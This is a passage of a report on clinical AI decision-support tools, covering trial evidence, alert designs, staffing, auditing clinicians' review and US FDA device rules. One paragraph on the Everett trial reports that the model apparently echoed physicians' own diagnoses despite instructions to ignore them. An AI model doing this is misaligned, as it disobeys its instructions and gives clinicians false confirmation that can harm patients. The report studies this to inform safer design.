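Looking at a light takes a second or two, but a red light helps only if the physician has time to act on it. The trial's plan allowed about 75 minutes for the six cases, so the trial provides little evidence about how the lights would work for a physician with eight patients.

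### Deciding first, or waiting

A tool can also withhold its advice until the clinician has formed an opinion. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this idea in 2021 with about 200 online volunteers, who chose ingredients to swap to cut the carbohydrate in a meal. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. Some volunteers had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. These volunteers followed wrong suggestions less often than people who immediately saw a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed many. Two other findings are discouraging for a design meant for tired clinicians. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

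In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through written descriptions of up to six real, anonymised cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first. The other group wrote down their own answers first, using ordinary references, and then pasted the case and their answers into the AI. They could keep or revise their answers after reading the AI's assessment and a comparison of it with their own.

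| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians' first answers, without AI | 75% | – |
| Physician decides first, then sees the AI's answer | 82% | 11 min 28 s |
| AI answers first | 85% | 10 min 31 s |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to the patient, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% CI 1.1 to 16). Deciding first showed no benefit here and may have led physicians to use good advice less.

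This is weak evidence against the design, because the researchers planted no errors. Deciding first is meant to help physicians resist wrong advice, and a model that scored 87% rarely gave them any. After the physicians had committed to an answer and then seen the AI's opinion, their scores for diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. They were still willing to change their answers, but deciding first didn't fully protect them from changing them for the worse. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time.

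Having the physician decide first unexpectedly affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of 29 cases from each group. The AI's answer included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of the cases where the physician had gone first, and in 3% of the others. The model was apparently copying the physician, even though it had been instructed to ignore the physician's answers. A physician who gets their own diagnosis back as a second opinion may become more confident for no good reason. Developers could probably prevent this by sending the model the case alone and adding the physician's answer only afterwards.

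The physicians who decided first took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference was 92 seconds when six people who hadn't followed the procedure were excluded. For 20 patients in a shift, that would add 19 to 31 minutes. Writing out three diagnoses with the evidence for each is unrealistic in a crowded department anyway.

A triage nurse could choose one of the five urgency levels before the software shows its own. This takes one click, so it might add almost no work. The nurse carries on if the two levels agree, but has a specific reason to look again if they differ. This design suits decisions that clinicians have to record anyway, but is much less suited to open-ended diagnosis.

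Fixed delays look worse, although Everett and colleagues didn't test them. A 30-second wait for each of 40 outputs would take 20 minutes. Volunteers with nothing else to do may spend the wait thinking about the problem, but an emergency physician will probably turn to another patient, in which case the delay would interrupt their work without making them think more about the output.

### Showing the model's reasons

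Many designers hope that clinicians will catch a tool's errors if they can see its reasons. Clinicians want to see those reasons too. In an experiment reported in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (Wysocki, Davies and colleagues, 2023), 20 of 23 participants wanted to know which patient features had contributed to a recommendation, and 22 wanted to know how uncertain it was.

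The participants, British clinicians who treated cancer patients with COVID-19, had to decide whether to admit or discharge ten fictional patients. A tool called CORONET gave each patient a score from 0 to 3 and recommended discharge for scores below 1. For the first five patients, participants saw only the score and the recommendation. For the other five, they also saw a chart of how past patients with different scores had fared, and a bar chart of the features that had raised or lowered the current patient's score.

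The explanations did not significantly change participants' trust, satisfaction or understanding of how the model reached its recommendation. Participants were slightly more likely to say that the tool would help when they were unsure (p = 0.056). The experiment had only 23 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. Everyone also saw the explanations second, so practice may have affected the comparison.

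One patient in each set had an incorrect recommendation for discharge. Wysocki and colleagues report that explanations reduced automation bias in some respects, but that a substantial group of participants relied on the model more because they used the explanation to confirm what they already believed. Some participants also found that the tool took more effort to use. One incorrect recommendation per condition is too few to show which effect was larger.

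The two errors show why this kind of explanation often fails. CORONET predicts how severe COVID-19 will be and does not account for cancer emergencies. One of the patients had failing kidneys because chemotherapy had broken down the tumour too quickly, a reason for admission that the model did not cover. A bar chart of the weight the model gave each feature can't show that the model left out the most important problem. To notice the omission, the clinician has to assess the patient independently, which is the work the explanation was supposed to make easier.

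Explanations may also make wrong advice harder to reject, especially for clinicians who have no time to check each step. A chatbot can explain a wrong answer as confidently as a right one, as in Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

An explanation is more likely to help if the clinician can check it faster than they could do the task. A physician can confirm the two numbers in "Possible sepsis because of heart rate 124 and lactate 4.1" in seconds, but "Possible sepsis because of the overall pattern" gives them nothing specific to check. Tools can also show uncertainty. UCSF is running a randomised trial to test whether confidence intervals help clinicians diagnose patients with chest pain or breathlessness.

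### Checking the clinician's decision in the background

All of these designs rely on the clinician to check the tool. In the opposite design, the clinician decides and the tool checks the decision, interrupting only for serious concerns. The best evidence for this design comes from AI Consult, which Penda Health uses in its clinics in and around Nairobi. These clinics provide primary and urgent care, not high-acuity care. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship and often have no senior colleague to ask.

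WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a visit by a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold. The tool, AI Consult, then suggested checking his heart because his heart rate was high, and Njeri heard a whooshing sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri had not suspected a heart problem, so had no reason to ask a chatbot about one.

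#### From a button to a background check

In Penda's first version, clinicians had to ask for feedback by pressing a button in the patient's record and choosing the kind they wanted. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months in 2024. Use of SHAKED fell, and the difference may be that Penda kept training people and offered a shorter version of the feedback, which became the favourite. But clinicians tended to skip Penda's tool when a case looked familiar, and Obong'o and colleagues warn that tools like this miss the errors of people who are wrongly confident.

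The second version, which Penda introduced in January 2025, needs no request. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe how it works. Whenever a clinician finishes typing in an important field, such as the main complaint, the clinical notes, the diagnosis or the medications, the software sends what they have written so far to GPT-4o. The model's answer then appears in one of three forms:

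- Green: a tick, meaning that the model found no problem.
- Yellow: a bell that the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red: a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though they don't have to follow it.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing right. It first ran the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. In another early version, acknowledging a red alert set off a new check of a half-written note, which produced more red alerts. Penda also had to relax the rules for missing details in the patient's history to avoid too many pop-ups. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting to see whether an alert was coming.

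#### Uptake and errors

Background checks ensure that the tool runs, but clinicians can still ignore its output. Korom and colleagues compared 57 clinicians who had AI Consult with 49 for whom it ran invisibly, across 39,849 visits. In the first weeks, the last check was still red for at least one part of the record in 35–40% of visits in both groups, so seeing the alerts made little difference. Penda then made the software faster, coached clinicians and showed them how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits ending with a red check fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at about 40% among those who could not.

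The effect on errors also grew after the first month. Independent physicians rated the records of a random sample of visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. During the first month, they found 6% fewer diagnostic errors and 4% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, differences that could have been due to chance. After that, the reductions were 16% and 13%. Based on the number of visits needed to prevent one error, these later reductions correspond to diagnostic errors in roughly 29% of visits with the tool and 35% without it, and treatment errors in roughly 49% and 57%.

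These results are encouraging but probably overstate the tool's benefit somewhat. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study and employed several of its authors. The raters saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation rather than in care. Pairs of raters also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error.

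Visits also took longer with AI Consult, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. Over 20 visits, that would add more than an hour. Most of the difference came from visits with many checks, which suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to alerts.

The table shows how reliable the colours were in the same study. For each colour of the final check, it gives the share of visits in which the raters found an error.

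| Final colour | Diagnostic error | Treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% |

A red alert is worth reading, but a green tick is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Because the tick looks like approval, clinicians can easily treat it as clearance, and those who do will miss problems the tool failed to flag (omission errors).

#### The 2026 trial

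*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a later, larger test of patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. They excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included return visits for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis and death.

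Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. WEMU reports this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which is misleading without the raw figures. The trial didn't show that patients did better with AI. Its results make a large benefit unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

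A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits, and the odds that they judged a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the tool added much less time than in the earlier study. Clinicians may have spent less time on the alerts because the trial added no new incentives to use the tool.

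The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice completely in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the panel thought their choice was justified in only 28.4%. The main problem at Penda was therefore that clinicians ignored good advice, not that they accepted bad advice. The design probably contributes to this, since clinicians have already made a decision and must change it to follow the alert.

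#### Whether it would work in an emergency department

A clinician at Penda usually sees one patient at a time and types during the visit. Penda had to retrain some clinicians who wrote their notes later, because a patient could have collected the medicine before the tool checked the note. Emergency physicians often treat first and write afterwards, so a check that starts when they finish a note would frequently come too late. A check that starts when they order a drug or discharge a patient might be in time.

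An alert about one patient may interrupt an emergency physician who is working on another. That makes each interruption more disruptive, and alert fatigue more likely if the alert threshold is too low. Even a justified alert helps only if the clinician sees it. During the early weeks of the 2025 study, an infant with fever and low oxygen died after AI Consult produced several red alerts recommending oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

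A trial in sicker patients would need fewer participants. Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the 2026 trial, told WEMU that a primary care trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment so rarely fails there. If 20% of emergency patients had a bad outcome instead of 2%, a trial could detect the same relative improvement with roughly 11,000 people.

### The designs compared

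| Design | Evidence | Time cost | Fit with time-critical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy and a traffic light | Scores rose 7.6 points in Qazi and colleagues' trial, with no split between right and wrong advice | A glance, plus the review of each red output | Fairly good: directs scarce attention, but weak against errors that the models share |
| Deciding first | Fewer wrong suggestions followed in Buçinca and colleagues' online experiment; no advantage over AI first in Everett and colleagues' trial, which had no planted errors | About 1 to 1.5 minutes per case with written answers; seconds for a single click | Good for decisions that clinicians record anyway, such as a triage level; poor for open-ended diagnosis |
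| Waiting for the advice | Fewer wrong suggestions followed in the same online experiment | 30 seconds per output in that experiment | Poor: clinicians will probably switch to another patient |
| Showing the model's reasons | No significant change in trust or understanding, and mixed effects on over-reliance, in Wysocki and colleagues' experiment | Reading time for each output | Limited, unless the clinician can confirm the reason in seconds |
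| Checking in the background | 16% fewer diagnostic errors in Korom and colleagues' study; better-rated decisions but no significant change in treatment failure in Agweyu and colleagues' trial | 3.4 minutes more per visit in the first study; no difference in the median in the second | Promising if the check runs when the clinician places an order; both studies were in primary care |

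## Staffing, training and monitoring in hospitals

A better screen design doesn't give physicians more time to act on a warning. Hospitals can also change how many patients each clinician has, when clinicians review the tool's output, who else checks it, and how any time the software saves is used. The evidence for these measures is mostly indirect, because none of the trials described so far varied staffing or review time and then counted the errors that went uncaught.

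### Making time for review

Limiting the number of patients per clinician reduces how many checks each clinician has to make and how many cases they have to keep in mind. On the evening shift, going from eight patients to six would cut the physician's checking time from 64 minutes to 48. A patient count would probably be good enough for setting the limit, since it explained most of the variation in Handel and colleagues' measure of load. The count should include boarded patients, who still need care and set off alerts.

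A limit on patients per physician doesn't add staff. If three physicians go from eight patients each to six, six people go back to the waiting room, and one of them may have an undiagnosed blood clot. So a limit makes sense mainly when the hospital can also call in another physician or move boarded patients to a ward. Sharing patients more evenly is cheaper, and it reduced testing in Handel and colleagues' simulation, but it won't help much when every physician is overloaded.

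Protected review time is a period when a clinician takes no new patients and nobody interrupts them. It suits drafted notes better than sepsis alerts, which can't wait. The end of the shift is a poor time for it, because by then the clinician has forgotten much of what the patients said. Clinicians who use a scribe may remember even less, because of the generation effect, which AHRQ describes as people remembering information better if they produced it themselves than if they read it. Ten minutes of review after every five patients would probably catch more errors than half an hour at the end of the shift.

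AI scribes are unlikely to save enough time to offset all of this extra review. Two extra minutes per note for 16 patients comes to 32 minutes, while AI scribes seem to save American emergency physicians about 20 to 25 minutes per shift. A hospital would have to fund the difference or limit the extra review to the riskiest parts of the note, such as drugs, allergies and symptoms recorded as absent.

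A second reader can catch some of the errors the first one misses. Suppose a physician catches 60% of serious errors and a colleague, checking independently, catches 60% of the rest. Together they catch 84%. But a colleague who sees a signature may assume that the signer checked the output. If the colleague then catches only 30% of the remaining errors, the total is 72%. Having a colleague check all 40 outputs from a shift would take 80 minutes, but checking only the two riskiest would take four.

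Choosing those two is difficult. In the Swedish breast-screening trial described earlier, the software sent the mammograms it rated riskiest to two readers and most of the others to one. That worked well there, but most emergency decisions can't wait for a second reader as a mammogram can. If the software's risk rating determines who gets a second reader, a patient it wrongly rates as safe also won't get one. A fixed rule may be safer, for example that a pharmacist checks every AI-suggested dose of certain drugs, or that a senior physician sees anyone with chest pain before they are sent home because of a low risk score.

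#### Saved minutes and extra patients

Hospitals can also undo the benefit of a tool by filling the saved time with more patients before they know whether the output is safe. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* reports that NHS England encouraged this use of the time in January 2026, saying that scribes could save two or three minutes per consultation and give clinicians more time to see other patients. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* describes a provider of NHS services, City Health Care Partnership, that instead uses the time saved by a scribe as protected time for staff education and training.

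A cautious hospital would keep patient numbers per shift unchanged for the first few months, compare errors in signed notes before and after introducing the tool, and then decide how much of the saved time to use for extra patients. This delay is a drawback when people are spending 12 hours in the department, so the hospital should set an end date in advance. Otherwise it could use the measurement as an excuse for never using a good tool fully.

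### Why a 95% acceptance rate means nothing by itself

Suppose a hospital's dashboard shows that clinicians accepted 95% of a tool's 2,000 outputs last month. This could describe excellent review or hardly any.

| | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Share of wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right 95% of the time, clinicians catch every error | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
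| Tool right 95% of the time, clinicians reject at random | 100 | 95 | 95 | 95% |
| Tool right 80% of the time, clinicians reject only errors | 400 | 300 | 0 | 75% |
| Tool right 99% of the time, clinicians catch most errors | 20 | 4 | 84 | 20% |

In every row, clinicians accepted 1,900 outputs. The acceptance rate is

a = t(1 − r) + (1 − t)w

where t is the tool's accuracy, r is the share of right outputs that clinicians reject, and w is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. Even a hospital that knows both a and t still has two unknowns. If both are 95%, w could be anything from 0% to 100%.

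The figure that matters for patient safety is w, the share of the tool's errors that the clinician does not catch. The hospital should report r alongside it, because clinicians could reduce w to zero by rejecting everything the tool recommends.

The overall acceptance rate is also a poor way to detect that clinicians are reviewing the tool's outputs less carefully. Suppose that the tool is wrong 5% of the time and that clinicians accept 40% of its errors in quiet hours and 70% in busy ones. This serious decline in review would raise the overall acceptance rate by only 1.5 percentage points. If busy clinicians also reject slightly more of the correct outputs, the rate may not change.

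### Finding outputs that nobody reviewed

The easiest measure of review is the time from output to acceptance, which the electronic record often stores already. A very short time is fairly good evidence that nobody reviewed the output after it appeared, since a physician can't read a 250-word note in five seconds. However, a physician who has just examined the patient may need only a moment to accept a sepsis alert. A long time is much weaker evidence of review, because the physician may have been with somebody else while the note was open. Clinicians will also learn to leave notes open if the hospital starts rewarding long times.

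Comparing quiet and crowded hours is more useful if the hospital looks at the same clinicians handling the same type of output. Even then, acceptance might rise because patients who arrive at busy times have simpler problems that the tool gets right more often, or because tired clinicians sensibly rely more on a good tool. A rise in acceptance, or a fall in the time clinicians take, therefore doesn't prove that review has got worse, but the hospital should use it to choose where to audit first.

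#### Auditing a sample

To estimate w, the hospital has to find out which outputs were wrong. A clinician who wasn't involved audits a sample of drafts, judging each against the recording, the patient's record and the patient's later course, preferably without seeing whether a colleague accepted it. The hospital then checks how many of the errors remain in the signed versions.

Auditors have to grade errors by seriousness, or minor ones will dominate the count. AHRQ cites a finding that scribes introduced errors into 70% of the notes they wrote, and many of those errors presumably made no difference to the patient.

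Serious errors are rare, so audits take a lot of time. If 2% of outputs are seriously wrong, an audit of 500 will find about ten. If clinicians accepted four of those, the estimate of w, the share of seriously wrong outputs that clinicians accept, would be 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 74%. At ten minutes per output, the audit would take 83 hours. The hospital could find more errors in the same time by auditing more of the outputs that clinicians accepted quickly or during crowded hours, but it would still need a random sample to show what is typical.

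The hospital must also have kept the draft note and the recording. If it stores only the signed note, nobody can tell what the clinician corrected, and if the supplier deletes the recording, nobody can check a note that says the patient had no chest pain. NHS England advises buyers to find out how long a product keeps its recordings, transcripts and final outputs, and to collect and analyse their monitoring data independently of the manufacturer.

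An audit of outputs will miss most omission errors, because a patient the software failed to flag has no alert to audit. The hospital therefore needs a second sample, drawn from patients who turned out to have sepsis or a clot, to see how many the tool missed and whether clinicians found them anyway.

#### Planting errors in a simulation

In a simulation, the hospital knows which outputs are wrong because it planted the errors, and no real patient is at risk. A session might include a false "no chest pain", a dose ten times too high and a septic patient without an alert, scattered among mostly correct outputs. Thirty clinicians with four planted errors each would give 120 chances to measure w, far more than the audit of 500 outputs provides.

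The hospital could also run the session once with two patients and once with eight, to test whether checking gets worse under load. The results will probably overstate how well clinicians check, because they know that somebody is watching and may suspect a trap. If they still miss half of the planted errors, the hospital has reason to worry about how many they miss on ordinary shifts.

### What hospitals have measured so far

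Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has described its monitoring in some detail in *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026). Staff who report a safety event can flag that AI was involved. A clinician from the AI governance team then joins the investigation, and dashboards track the number, type and severity of events for each tool and location. The paper gives no counts, so it doesn't show whether the monitoring has caught much.

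A flag also works only if someone notices the error. If a physician signs a false note and nobody finds out, the dashboard will show zero events, just as it would if the note were correct. Patients are less likely to catch these errors than others because, as Joyce and colleagues point out, they often can't see that a clinician used AI. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that Joyce and colleagues suggest as an early warning have the same weakness, but they take so little effort to use that they are probably worth having.

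Penda Health's count of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert, described earlier, is closer to what a hospital needs because it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. Hospitals could also start from Inova's editing times. But Penda runs outpatient clinics, and neither measure gives the share of wrong outputs that clinicians accepted.

Many hospitals haven't taken even the first step of measuring the tool's accuracy on their own patients. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, cite research showing that 61% of US hospitals using AI had done this and 44% had tested for bias. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and Palmieri and colleagues think that smaller ones are more likely to trust the vendor's assurances. They argue that it would be more rational to do much of this work once, centrally, than to have thousands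 of hospitals repeat it. That seems at least partly right for the tool's accuracy, but less so for w, which also depends on how many patients each clinician has and how well they know the tool.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) has similar worries about scribes. It has opened an investigation after finding that adoption was accelerating while national work focused more on efficiency than on risk. It also found signs that hospitals' systems for recognising and reporting AI incidents were immature (HSSIB, *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*). It expects to publish its report in summer 2027, when many more hospitals will be using the software.

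### What training changes

AI-literacy courses teach clinicians roughly how the software works, what it is good for and how it goes wrong. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance from the Joint Commission (the main US hospital accreditor) and the Coalition for Health AI (an industry group), recommends also teaching a shared vocabulary and the hospital's own policies, with separate training for each role and tool. For AI scribes, NHS England suggests teaching users how to dictate, how to ask patients for permission, and that they remain responsible for reviewing and revising the output. The training AHRQ recommends is closer to the skill clinicians need, because it covers when to rely on a tool, when to question it, and how to intervene when its output conflicts with their own judgement.

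Knowing that a tool can be wrong doesn't seem to be enough to prevent errors. Planted errors misled many of the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' first trial, and the students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment made many errors despite a warning to double-check. The training and the warning may still have helped somewhat, since neither experiment had a comparison group without them. But the results show that hospitals can't treat a completed course as proof of safe use.

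Coaching clinicians on their own use of the tool may have helped at Penda, but it coincided with other changes, so its separate effect is unknown.

Simulating a failure, unlike teaching about it, requires the clinician to notice the problem, find the evidence and overrule the software, and shows them immediately whether they succeeded. In a 2008 laboratory experiment, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated process-control system with an automated aid for diagnosing faults. Those who experienced failures of the aid during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it might fail, but their checks were still incomplete. The study was small and involved a different job, but its comparison is relevant to hospitals, which could repeat it with their own residents.

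If half the outputs in a training simulation are wrong, clinicians may learn to distrust a tool that is right 95% of the time and reject its good advice. Most of the outputs should be correct so that the simulation is closer to real work, although this makes sessions longer and duller.

Training does not give clinicians more time to check a decision-support tool's outputs. Suppose a course raises the share of errors they catch in the outputs they check from 40% to 60%. If they have time to check only half of the outputs during a shift, they will catch 30% of all errors, while untrained colleagues with time to check every output would catch 40%.

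#### Trainees

A further problem is that doctors in training may never learn to do unaided the work they are supposed to check. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and other emergency medicine organisations have changed their position on this. The March version of ACEP's *Statement of Principles* (2026) encouraged trainees to demonstrate clinical reasoning and skills before bringing AI into their practice. The July version still puts those skills first but adds "progressive, supervised integration" of AI as competence grows. The newer wording is more realistic, given that younger physicians in the Japanese survey were the most likely to use language models for clinical decisions, but it requires supervisors who have time to supervise.

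### What professional and safety bodies recommend

Official advice on AI in hospitals is now plentiful, but little of it deals with workload.

| Source | What it recommends | What it offers on workload |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Regular testing, monitoring scaled to risk, a dashboard, training for each role | No measure on staffing or review time |
| AHRQ | AI categories in incident reports, comparison of real performance with vendors' figures, training on when to question a tool | None in its advice, although the same brief links automation bias to high workload |
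| ACEP | Training before deployment, independent validation, accountability shared with vendors and institutions | Validation for time-critical work, but nothing on staffing |
| NHS England | User approval of outputs before anyone acts on them, audits of notes, incident reviews | Ways to correct errors without much delay, and one example of protected time for training |
| Joyce and colleagues | Second checks, tracking of how people use each tool, retraining, loss of access for serious misuse | Safeguards should be practical and not create "undue burden" |

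None of the five includes a limit on patients per clinician or a minimum time for review. The AHRQ row is the most surprising. Despite the link it draws to workload, AHRQ's *Understanding the AI Wave* (2025), the brief in question, advises clinicians who lack information about a tool to "proceed cautiously" and monitor its output closely. A physician with eight patients can't do much with that. (Biro and Salvador wrote the brief under contract, and its contents aren't necessarily the agency's own views.)

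Other recommendations also amount mainly to telling clinicians to be careful. ECRI, an American patient safety organisation, recommends that training materials tell clinicians to use their own judgement and seek second opinions on AI-generated diagnoses, according to the American Hospital Association's *How to Safely Use AI for Diagnosis* (2026). Second opinions would help, but only if someone is free to give them. Two of ECRI's other recommendations give more of the work to the hospital, which would assess whether a tool is usable on human-factors principles and require documentation of how AI affected the diagnosis. The documentation would help auditors but give staff more to write.

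Joyce and colleagues are the most direct about the limits of human review, calling it "not foolproof" because of automation bias. They recommend safeguards that keep clinicians engaged and appropriately sceptical, but don't specify how a department should find time for them.

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI recommend frequent checks for tools that inform or drive clinical decisions, and only periodic checks for tools that help with administration or documentation. Matching the checks to the risk is sensible, but classing a tool that drafts notes as documentation understates its risk, because the next physician may read "no chest pain" in the note and decide not to order an electrocardiogram.

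The Joint Commission hasn't made the guidance a condition of accreditation. In 2026 it launched a voluntary certification, which covers a hospital's governance, data management, bias reduction, monitoring and training but doesn't certify individual tools, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A certificate would show that a hospital has a monitoring process, but not that its w is low. Angus, Khera and colleagues argue more broadly in *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* that most standards for responsible AI concentrate on monitoring for safety or on compliance with process measures, and don't address whether patients do better.

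In Britain, the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's latest position statement on AI, RCEM (2025), covers its use in trainees' reflective logs. The college's earlier statement, RCEM (2022), calls for careful evaluation of the technology's strengths and limitations before clinical use. It dates from December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, so it can't have drawn on much experience of physicians typing cases into a chatbot.

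National bodies have decent reasons not to prescribe staffing levels for AI. Departments differ, nobody has tested how many patients a clinician can have before review fails, and a rule that hospitals can't afford will change little. A hospital can still estimate how much work a tool's outputs will take to check before it approves the tool. Joyce and colleagues describe how Bryan Health, another American system, has five groups of specialists who each use 12 questions to assess a proposed AI product, covering matters such as workflow, security and bias. A hospital with a similar process could also ask how many outputs the tool will produce per shift, how long each takes to check, and who will have the time. If there were 40 outputs and each took two minutes, the applicant would have to find 80 minutes in somebody's shift or explain which outputs can safely go unchecked.

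## Medical device rules and legal liability

In the US, software that supports clinical decisions is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if clinicians can check the basis of its advice for themselves. Hospitals can choose how much time to set aside for this review.

### The four US criteria

Congress created the test in December 2016, when it narrowed the definition of a medical device in the 21st Century Cures Act. Decision-support software falls outside the definition if it meets all four of these criteria, given here in simplified form:

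1. It doesn't process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from sources such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's blood results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, or makes recommendations about them.
4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

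If the software fails any of these criteria, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can regulate it as a device, and the developer may need clearance or approval before selling it. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, FDA guidance dated 29 January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the criteria. The guidance isn't binding, so developers can propose other ways of meeting them.

FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, and how they built and tested it. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. But FDA doesn't think software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can meet this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that this lack of time also increases automation bias in urgent situations.

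The FDA therefore considers the sepsis pop-up from the evening shift a device, along with software that checks blood results and ECG reports for signs of a heart attack. A drug allergy warning usually isn't a device if the physician can see what it is based on.

FDA is more confident than the evidence justifies that time pressure makes people follow wrong advice more often. It cites one 2004 conference paper, published by an aeronautics institute, and the experiments described earlier had conflicting results. But the rule can be justified without that claim, because a physician with two minutes can't study how an algorithm was validated.

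A bigger weakness is that the fourth criterion depends on what the developer intends and discloses rather than on what clinicians do. A tool for choosing a long-term treatment can meet it even if the physician has eight patients and never opens the explanation. FDA says developers may sometimes need usability tests. But at a public briefing in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations on which tests would show that clinicians can review the advice.

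Clinicians don't gain time when a tool fails the criterion, either. FDA oversight may make a sepsis alert more accurate, but the physician still has to go to the bedside to check it.

### What changed from the 2022 version

FDA revised its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and corrected the new version on 29 January. The main change for emergency care is that FDA now considers urgency only under the fourth criterion, where it relates more clearly to clinicians' ability to review the software's recommendations. The 2022 guidance excluded urgent tools under the third criterion, and critics objected that Congress had not mentioned time in that criterion. The law firm Covington concludes that FDA has not changed its overall approach to urgent software.

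FDA has become more lenient about tools that give a single answer. Under the 2022 version of its guidance, a tool generally had to offer a list of options, even when only one made clinical sense. FDA still considers a single specific answer to fail the third criterion, but it no longer intends to enforce the device rules if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Tools for urgent decisions don't qualify for this exception because they fail the fourth criterion.

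The new version also advises developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid information overload. That is sensible for a busy department, where a 20-page account of the algorithm would allow review without making it more likely.

The four criteria haven't changed, because only Congress can change them. FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical. Covington points out that the guidance doesn't directly address AI, including chatbots for clinicians, although FDA presented it as being about AI.

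### Three tools under the test

| Tool | FDA's position | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Long-term risk score for heart disease | Doesn't intend to enforce device rules | When a single score is "clinically appropriate" |
| The same score for the next 24 hours | Regulates it as a device | Which other 24-hour predictions leave time for review |
| General language model consulted in an emergency | No direct answer | Whether a physician's urgent use matters if the developer didn't intend it |

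The first two examples come from FDA. The long-term score uses a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test to predict future cardiovascular events. FDA says the same software fails the fourth criterion if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because the clinician would have to act before they could consider the basis of the prediction.

The 24 hours aren't a firm limit, though. Deoras said that a prediction of harm within 24 hours doesn't necessarily fail, but he didn't explain how to tell which ones do. He also said that use in acute or intensive care doesn't automatically make a tool a device. A prediction that a patient's potassium will be low tomorrow morning might leave an hour for review, while a warning of cardiac arrest wouldn't. A developer whose tool falls between these would have to ask FDA.

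The language model is the hardest of the three to classify. Deoras said that software using one may meet the fourth criterion if it lets clinicians adequately review the basis for its recommendations. A product that gives physicians a list of possible diagnoses with links to good sources might therefore escape regulation, but probably not if the developer marketed it for deciding what to do in the next five minutes.

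A general chatbot may not be a medical device, because its developer may not intend it for diagnosis or treatment. The guidance doesn't address what happens when a physician uses it for those purposes on a patient who is getting worse. Most likely, the urgent use doesn't by itself make the chatbot a device, and the physician is responsible for checking its output. If so, the chatbot gets no regulatory scrutiny even when it is used under the same time pressure that subjects the sepsis alert to scrutiny.

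Notes drafted by software may escape too. According to Covington, FDA has previously signalled that some software for clinical documentation is administrative support.

### European and British rules

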